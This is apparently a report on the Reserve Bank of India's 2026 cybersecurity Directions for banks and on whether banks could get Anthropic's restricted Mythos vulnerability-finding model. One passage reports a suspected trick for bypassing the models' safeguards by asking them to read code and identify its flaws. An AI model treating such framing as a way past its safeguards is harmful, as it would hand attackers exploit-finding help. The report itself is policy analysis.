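A bank remains accountable for security when it uses outside companies. It must assess whether it depends too heavily on one supplier, test recovery together with its suppliers, and secure the right to audit them. Contracts must also let the RBI inspect the supplier. The most detailed requirements concern companies that run the switches connecting cash machines to banks. The Directions list 24 controls for banks to write into contracts with these companies, including changing default passwords and promptly repairing vulnerabilities.

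These duties apply to each bank individually. The RBI's exercise to map links between banks and suppliers is better suited to finding companies that many banks depend on.

### How the rules change for co-operative banks

Urban co-operative banks have their own version of the rules, the RBI's *Urban Co-operative Banks* (2026). It assigns each bank to one of four levels based on its digital services and its connections to payment systems, not the amount of money it holds. The duties are cumulative, so a Level III bank must also meet those of Levels I and II.

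| Level | Which banks | Examples of duties |
|---|---|---|
| I | All urban co-operative banks | Cybersecurity policy, inventory, tracking of patches, offline backups, incident reports within six hours |
| II | Banks that reach the central payment systems through another member and offer internet or mobile banking, or connect directly to certain other payment services | An official responsible for security, vulnerability assessments every six months, yearly penetration tests |
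| III | Direct members of the central payment systems, and banks with their own cash machine switch or a link to SWIFT, the international payment messaging network | Detection of unusual activity, central control of access to critical systems, plans for rapid recovery |
| IV | Members of the central payment systems, direct or indirect, that have both a switch and a SWIFT link, or that host data centres or provide software for other banks | A security operations centre, an independent CISO, participation in cyber drills |

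Two banks with equal deposits can be at different levels. A bank that serves customers only at its counters is at Level I, while one with its own cash machine switch is at Level III. This is sensible because the second bank offers attackers more ways in and can do more damage to others if it fails. Each bank assesses its own level, so some might be tempted to choose one that is too low, but the RBI can easily check whether a bank belongs to a payment system.

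Size still matters in practice, because small banks are less likely to have complex digital services and can afford fewer specialists. Commercial banks must have a CISO and a round-the-clock operations centre, whereas co-operative banks need these only at Level IV. Even at that level, a separate board committee for IT is optional. The rules on recovery tests are also less strict, since a Level II bank must carry them out "at periodic intervals" with no minimum frequency.

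Even at the lightest level, the basic requirements run to 93 paragraphs, which is a lot for a bank with a handful of branches. Some are very simple, such as a warning against passwords made from the bank's name followed by "@123". The bank may need outside help with others, such as mapping how data moves between it, its suppliers and its customers.

Level I banks don't have to regularly carry out vulnerability assessments or penetration tests of their systems. They must restrict internet use in their branches to separate computers, which gives attackers fewer ways in. They must also keep offline backups on a detachable device, which is a good protection against ransomware. This backup requirement is more specific than the one for commercial banks.

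The levels do not solve the problem of shared suppliers. A co-operative bank that provides software for others falls under Level IV, but a technology company that does the same work, like C-Edge, is not a bank, so the RBI can impose requirements on it only through its contracts with banks. A bank at Level II or above whose main banking system runs on a supplier's shared platform must have the supplier test both the software and the machines that host it. Such tests might have found the unpatched server through which criminals attacked C-Edge in 2024, if they had covered that server.

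### What changed between April and July

The RBI received 767 comments on the 64 drafts, according to its 31 July press release, *Reserve Bank of India issues Consolidated Supervisory Directions* (2026). The RBI used the comments that made the text clearer or more accurate. The final version for commercial banks has the same 233 paragraphs as the April draft, and the same deadlines for reporting, testing and recovery drills.

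Most of the edits replace "etc." with a fuller list or correct a cross-reference. A few affect what banks must do. One changes the draft's "may" to "shall", so that a bank must take a structured approach to hiring and keeping staff for its security operations centre. Another makes it clearer that a bank must require its suppliers to protect their email systems. Both changes could help against AI-driven attacks, but neither mentions them, and both would be useful even without Mythos.

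The April draft of the rules for urban co-operative banks, the RBI's *Urban Co-operative Banks* (2026), already has the four levels and the same conditions for each. The final text does not mention AI either.

### What the Directions leave to the advisory

Some general rules cover AI without naming it. Banks must evaluate the security risks of any new technology, and may use it in critical systems only when their IT and security staff are reasonably comfortable with it. Banks must also control and log privileged access, which should include an AI agent's access to a payment server. They must prepare for zero-day attacks too, whether a person or an AI model found the flaw.

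The RBI addresses AI directly in the advisory, which covers faster attacks, cloned voices and the permissions of AI agents. The Directions do not require banks to assess how their defences would cope with an attacker who has a model like Mythos.

The RBI's press release of 31 July also provides some evidence that the advisory was strong guidance. It describes the 64 Directions as the "sole library of instructions" that the supervision department administers. That department issued the advisory, yet the advisory's AI measures are missing from the rules for the commercial banks that received it. The RBI evidently did not regard those measures as standing instructions of the same kind.

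### Immediate effect and the burden on banks

The lack of a transition period attracted the most attention. Ogma, a consultancy, warns that banks with compliance programmes built around the 2016 framework and its three annexes are now measuring themselves against rules that no longer exist. DSCI (2026), the industry body, notes that earlier circulars gave banks time to prepare, but welcomes the immediate start as a push to invest in security.

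The change was probably smaller than both make it sound. DSCI describes the tests as much more prescriptive than before and presents the CISO's independence from the head of IT as an important organisational change. But the RBI issued the Directions on an "as is" basis, meaning that it carried over existing requirements. A bank that already complied would mostly have had to match its old controls to new paragraph numbers. A bank that was behind on the old rules had no extra time to catch up, but it was already required to comply.

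The paperwork still takes time. If a bank has 300 controls in its compliance records and needs half an hour to match each one to the new text, the work takes 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks for one person. In the summer of 2026, that person might also have been needed to carry out the action plan that the RBI had wanted by the end of June.

DSCI expects the six-hour deadline to force banks to replace manual reporting with automated detection and escalation. It also thinks less mature banks need to improve their CISO's independence, data classification and supplier oversight.

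The Reserve Bank of India issued closely matching documents for commercial banks and payments banks on the same day, both with immediate effect. DSCI's brief could mislead smaller institutions because it says that small finance banks, payments banks and local area banks remain outside the scope "for now", which is true of the document for commercial banks.

The RBI came closest to replying in its July press release, which said it had set aside suggestions that went beyond consolidation and would examine them separately. In April, it had also said that the new arrangement would reduce the compliance burden by making instructions easier to find and understand. This should help small banks, which no longer have to search through hundreds of circulars, but it does not give them more engineers.

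The repeal should make that search shorter. The RBI's *Consolidation of Supervisory Instructions* (2026), a circular issued with the final rules, withdrew 628 old circulars, two more than the RBI had planned in April. Some had become obsolete, and their contents do not appear in the new Directions.

### Later rules, up to December 2026

When the RBI asked banks in the autumn for proof that they were following existing rules, the July Directions were the obvious standard for commercial banks. In the same meetings, the RBI also used its supervision to ask about AI, which it had not yet written into the Directions.

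It also changed the rules on fraud. New provisions for commercial banks will apply to electronic transactions from 1 January 2027 and replace the existing limits on customers' liability, according to Probe42's *RBI*, a summary of the amendment. They define terms such as negligence and a breach at a third party, which matter in disputes between a bank and a customer over who should bear a loss. If the new rules make banks pay more often, they will give banks a financial reason to prevent fraud, including fraud that uses AI to imitate a customer or an employee. The provisions do not cover how quickly a bank patches its servers.

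As of 24 November, all the November entries in the RBI's index of circulars concerned securitisation, the practice of bundling loans for sale to investors (RBI, 2026). The index might not include confidential messages to banks, however, and the RBI had already used one, the April advisory, to address AI-driven attacks.

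## Who could test with Mythos, and whether it mattered

When the IMF issued its warning in May 2026, several American banks could use Mythos to search their own software for flaws. Euro area banks could not, and no Indian bank had said publicly that it could. Anthropic gave a few unnamed Indian organisations access in June, and by September ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing a later version of Mythos. No euro area bank had publicly confirmed access by early December. The lack of access mattered less than the spring's diplomacy suggested, because publicly available models soon caught up with Mythos and banks found flaws faster than they could repair them.

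### The terms of Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched the programme with 11 partners. Nine were technology companies: Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon Web Services, the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, and the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The other two were the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, and the bank JPMorganChase. Anthropic also gave Mythos to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Members could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software, for example by simulating break-ins.

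Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage. After that, members would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) that the model read and $125 per million that it wrote. A scan that read ten million tokens of code and wrote one million would cost $375. A large bank could afford thousands of these scans, so banks were kept out because they lacked Anthropic's permission, not because of the price.

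JPMorganChase was the only bank on the public list, but Reuters reported in April (Azhar, Dastin and Rosemain) that Bank of America had been in the programme from the start. Other American banks later said they also had access.

Members were supposed to tell each other what they learned, as far as they could. By late May they could also share findings with outsiders, according to The Next Web. The American bank that spoke at the ECB's meeting on 26 May would have had little to offer without that permission.

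### The euro area's wait

On 21 April, two people told Reuters that European banks might have Mythos within days or weeks, in a report carried as The Star's *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026). The same day, Joachim Nagel, who heads Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, and sits on the ECB's Governing Council, called for access for "all relevant institutions". He argued that if only large American companies could use the model, they would have a competitive advantage over everyone else, according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026).

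Unlike some other bankers, Sewing, the head of Deutsche Bank, said it was right to limit access to Mythos for the time being, even though everyone was trying to get it, according to techpartner.news' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*.

A week later, Nagel's colleague Michael Theurer wanted the European Commission and governments to officially ask Anthropic, "or rather the United States", for access to Mythos, according to The Star's *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says* (2026). He evidently thought the American government could influence the decision. He also worried that companies without the technology might depend on help from states, according to it-daily's *Banks worried*.

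European Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis confirmed on 4 May that the EU was talking to Anthropic. A few days later Lagarde complained that the ECB was at a disadvantage without Mythos, and by mid-May Spanish officials described the talks as effectively stalled. Japan's three largest banks looked likely to get Mythos by the end of May, according to Insurance Journal. Anthropic was therefore willing to give foreign banks access, and neither side has explained publicly why euro area banks had to wait.

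As a substitute, the ECB encouraged American banks to share their findings. This works best for software that many banks use. If an American bank finds a flaw in a common database program, a bank in Madrid needs only the program's name and version to check its own machines. Sharing works poorly for software that a bank wrote itself, because a flaw in one bank's payment system reveals nothing about another's. Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, favoured the same method. Canepa reported that he told journalists in July it was "about getting in a room" and working out how to share knowledge of vulnerabilities.

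Among the banks the ECB supervises, those with headquarters in the euro area did not have access to Mythos. The ECB also supervises European units of JPMorganChase and other American groups, whose parent companies could use it.

On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes them mainly as suppliers of critical infrastructure, such as power, water and healthcare, and makers of widely used software. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) notes that the company declined to name them. The countries included Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands and Belgium, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*.

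Canepa wrote that euro area banks were still excluded on 7 July, the day the ECB demanded action plans from them. The new members in those six countries were therefore probably not banks. Banks could still benefit if the new members included their electricity or software suppliers.

### India's requests

By 17 April, the Indian companies One97 Communications, which owns the payment app Paytm, Razorpay and Pine Labs had pressed Anthropic to let them test their systems with Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). The NPCI, which runs India's shared payment systems, was also seeking early access with a small group of banks. It wanted to find zero-days before Anthropic released the model more widely, Tech Observer reported.

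The NPCI was a sensible candidate to test with Mythos. If 300 banks send payments through its network, one repair there protects all of them, whereas if each bank had its own licence for the model, they might all just find the same flaw.

By late May, Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services were testing their software for weaknesses that Mythos might exploit, according to officials cited in Bloomberg's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026). Infosys makes Finacle, a widely used program for running bank accounts, and wanted to develop patches for it. The officials said the tests took place in a secure environment, but it is unclear whether the companies were using Mythos itself or preparing for an attacker who had it.

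India was among the countries in the June extension. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reported a few Indian members but did not name them. Some later coverage wrongly treated this as access for the whole country. On 5 June RBI Deputy Governor Swaminathan said he was still waiting for details of the companies and financial firms that would take part, and that the RBI would then decide with the government and other regulators how to use the opportunity. Kawale and Panda reported that fintech companies that had applied were still waiting in mid-June.

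If Indian officials told banks not to use Mythos, they did so informally, because none of the RBI's published rules forbids it. The July Directions do not mention AI. According to KPMG's summary, the April advisory limits staff to AI tools that their bank has approved, which would slow a bank that wanted to use Mythos but not stop it. The RBI was cautious in April, when NDTV's *RBI In Talks With Banks To Assess Risks Posed By Anthropic's Mythos* reported that it was preparing guidelines for banks that sign contracts for AI models. But by June it reportedly wanted banks to test their defences with AI, which is hard to reconcile with a general ban. Before the June extension, an instruction not to use Mythos would have had little effect on banks that could not get it.

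### The export-control interruption

On 12 June, ten days after the extension, the American government barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was Mythos 5 with stronger restrictions, for general use. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans, so it shut both models down for everyone for almost three weeks (Lakshmi T, 2026, in *Explained*).

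Anthropic said the government had not given it details of the security concern. It believed the cause was a narrow trick for bypassing the models' safeguards, in which a user asked the model to read code and identify its flaws. If so, the dispute was about a request that bank security staff would make every day.

The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Fable 5 returned for general use, but Mythos 5 returned only for approved American organisations, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Foreign members therefore went without Mythos 5 for longer than American ones.

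The order did not change euro area banks' access to Mythos 5, because they had none. The Indian members may have lost access, but Anthropic has not said which version they had. If they had the older Mythos Preview, they could have kept using it because the order did not cover it, though Anthropic was replacing it with Mythos 5 that month.

The RBI wanted gap assessments by 30 June. An Indian bank outside the programme that had planned to test with Fable 5 would have lost it for the last 18 days before the deadline, but it could have switched to another company's model, as some customers did. The ESRB published its warning about dependence on foreign firms and governments a week after the models returned.

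### Who had what by December 2026

| Institution | Anthropic model | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Euro area banks | No Mythos model publicly confirmed | Could apply from October through a vetting programme |
| ENISA | Mythos 5, confirmed on 10 September | Defensive use only, without the newer Mythos 5.1 |
| A few unnamed Indian organisations | Mythos Preview, from June | Glasswing membership |
| NPCI | Claude, for an AI platform it was building in September | Access to a Mythos model not confirmed |
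| Regulated Indian firms | Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 | Processing inside India, from October |

ENISA's access took more than three months to arrange. Anthropic offered it after a meeting with the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May, but the EU first had to set up a secure way to use the model, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The two sides also had to agree on how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems, heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports.

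OpenAI gave ENISA access more quickly than Anthropic did. ENISA had GPT-6 Astra about a week after the model's release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. It had already received the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Newman (2026) in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*. The comparison makes OpenAI look slightly better than it should, because OpenAI released Astra to the public, whereas Anthropic has never publicly released a Mythos model.

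Political pressure may have helped bring about the agreement, though the Commission has not said whether it did, according to The Next Web. Thirty members of the European Parliament had demanded access for ENISA in May. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had said the EU would make sure it got access, if needed, once its enforcement powers under the AI Act began in August, according to IAPP. Those powers allow officials to examine a model but do not entitle banks to use one. DORA does not entitle them to either. It requires banks to test their systems but does not guarantee them the tools, as ActuIA's *AI & Banks* observes.

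The Commission wants a more regular procedure for the next model, so it is writing a blueprint with ENISA for "structured access" to advanced AI. The plan includes a secure testing platform, built with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. As of September, the platform was due by the end of 2026, and the Commission had not announced its completion by early December. A shared platform could spare each authority a separate negotiation like ENISA's. It would help banks directly only if they could bring their own software to it, which is unclear from the public descriptions.

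Anthropic made the bigger change for banks on 6 October, when it expanded its Cyber Verification Program. Security teams can now apply for one of three levels of access, all of which include Mythos 5.1, and Glasswing's members move to the "Specialized Access" level. A bank no longer needs an invitation, but it must pass the vetting. The program also offers the next version, Mythos 5.2, at $8 and $40 per million tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The scan that cost $375 at the original prices now costs $120.

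Banks could also use Mythos indirectly. In August, Anthropic upgraded Claude Security, its code-scanning tool, to run on Mythos 5 for business customers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense*. A bank that subscribed could have the model search its code and suggest patches, though a qualified person still had to approve each change.

### Does a bank need the attackers' tool?

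The argument for access is that an attacker with a better model will find flaws that a bank's own tools miss, and the bank can't repair flaws it hasn't found. American banks' experience gives this some support, since Mythos flagged scores of weaknesses that their earlier checks had missed. But those banks were also searching much harder than before, so the findings may not be due entirely to the model.

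Elderson accepted that euro area banks were at a disadvantage, but he told the ECB's newsletter that "lack of access is not an excuse for inaction" and that, if anything, it made action more critical. He wanted banks to search for vulnerabilities with the AI tools they had and to patch faster. He did not estimate how much of the risk this would remove, and he did not claim that banks had no need of Mythos.

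In April, Mythos was far better than the models banks could buy at building exploits, but its lead in finding flaws was less clear. The developers of curl had removed more than 200 bugs with other AI tools before Mythos found one more vulnerability. Defenders mainly need to find flaws, but building exploits also helps them because a working exploit proves that a flaw is dangerous and should be fixed first. Without one, a bank has to guess, and software makers' ratings of which flaws attackers will exploit are not very reliable.

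By the autumn the gap had narrowed a great deal. Anthropic called Opus 5.5, a model on general sale, its "most capable cyber model yet" in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Its test results bear this out:

| Model | Who could use it | CVE Rediscovery | CyScenarioBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | Vetted organisations | 78.3% | 61.7% |
| Opus 5.5, without safeguards | Anyone, but with safeguards | 81.3% | 67.6% |
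| Mythos 5.2 | Vetted organisations | 89.6% | 76.3% |

CVE is the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, so the first test's name suggests that it measures how many of them a model can find again. Opus 5.5 beat the restricted Mythos 5.1 on both tests, and Mythos 5.2 then retook the lead. A bank that relied on the best public model was therefore about one version behind the restricted models.

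The phrase "without safeguards" matters because the public version of Opus 5.5 blocks some requests that look like hacking, and a bank testing its own defences makes such requests routinely. Banks that Anthropic has verified get a version that blocks less. By the end of 2026, whether Anthropic had verified a bank therefore mattered more in practice than which model the bank could buy.

A hypothetical example shows why Elderson put so much weight on repair. Suppose a bank's software contains 100 serious flaws and the bank repairs half of those it finds. If its model finds 80 flaws, 60 remain after repairs, and if a better model finds 90, 55 remain. If the bank keeps the weaker model but repairs three-quarters of what it finds, only 40 remain.

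The example treats all flaws as equally serious. If one of the ten extra flaws that the better model finds would let an attacker into the payment system, the bank would badly want to know about it, though it would still have to repair it. Anthropic wrote in June that the bottleneck had become verifying, disclosing and patching flaws, which supports Elderson, but in the same post it said that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced tools, which supports his critics.

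On this evidence, Elderson was right about which work should come first. A better model could help a bank that patches within days, but a longer list of flaws does little for one that takes three months to install a patch. Suppliers also had a stronger case for access than most banks, because a company like Infosys can fix its own software for all of its customers.

Supervisors also needed access to Mythos to decide what to require of banks. The ECB and the RBI told banks to prepare for the model based on what they had learned about its abilities from Anthropic, American and British authorities, and the press. With access, they could have first checked how fast it turned a real patch into an attack. ENISA can now run such tests for the EU, but the Commission has not said whether it will share the results with banking supervisors.

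### Showing internal systems to a foreign supplier

A model has to read a bank's code to search it for weaknesses. If the model runs on a supplier's computers abroad, the bank is sending a description of its systems out of the country, along with a list of any weaknesses the model finds. Indian fintech companies raised this concern in June and also cited the rules that keep payment data in India. A similar concern was behind ENISA's long negotiation over Anthropic's access to EU systems.

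The worry has a basis in Anthropic's terms. By default, Anthropic keeps the data customers send to Mythos models for 30 days to check for misuse. It is preparing an arrangement in which the data stays on the customer's own systems and only automated checks run on it. Until that is ready, some verified customers can keep existing agreements under which Anthropic stores nothing.

In October, Anthropic began processing requests to three of its models inside India through Amazon's cloud service, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic brings in-country Claude inference to India via Amazon Bedrock* (2026). This helps regulated firms comply with rules on where data may go. The three models do not include Opus 5.5 or any version of Mythos, so a bank that wants the strongest tool may still have to send its code abroad.

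European banks have looked for a European supplier. BNP Paribas, the euro area's largest bank by assets, is helping the French company Mistral develop a cybersecurity model, according to The Next Web's *BNP Paribas works with Mistral on a European answer to Anthropic’s Mythos*. In May the model had no release date. It would reduce the risk of a foreign government cutting off access, as happened in June, but the bank would still be exposed if attackers had a better model.

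Banks can also limit what they reveal. Open-source components are already public, so scanning them reveals nothing, and a bank can submit one program at a time with the passwords and server addresses removed. But the model may then miss attacks that combine flaws in several systems, which is one of the things Mythos did best.

### Would wider access lead to leaks?

Each new member of a restricted programme is another place from which somebody could steal access. If every member had a 0.5% chance a year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one doing so in a year would be about 22% with 50 members (1 − 0.995^50) and about 63% with 200, the number in Glasswing after June.

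Unauthorised users may have reached Mythos in April, even though only a small group had access. The report comes from the aggregator Multibagg AI, which relies on television transcripts and gives few details. Anthropic required the members who joined in June to meet its security standards before they could start, which should lower the risk for each one.

A member bank that uses Mythos through Anthropic's service never holds a copy of the model, so an outsider could steal the bank's login but not the model itself. Anthropic can monitor the account's activity and close it, though perhaps only after an attacker has found something useful. Theft of the model would be far worse, because nobody could take back a stolen copy.

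Sewing's view that it was right to restrict Mythos "for now" was reasonable in April, when few other models could match it and most of the flaws it had found were still unfixed. The argument weakened with each release of a comparable model. After OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra on general sale in September, keeping a euro area bank out of Glasswing did little to keep such abilities from attackers.
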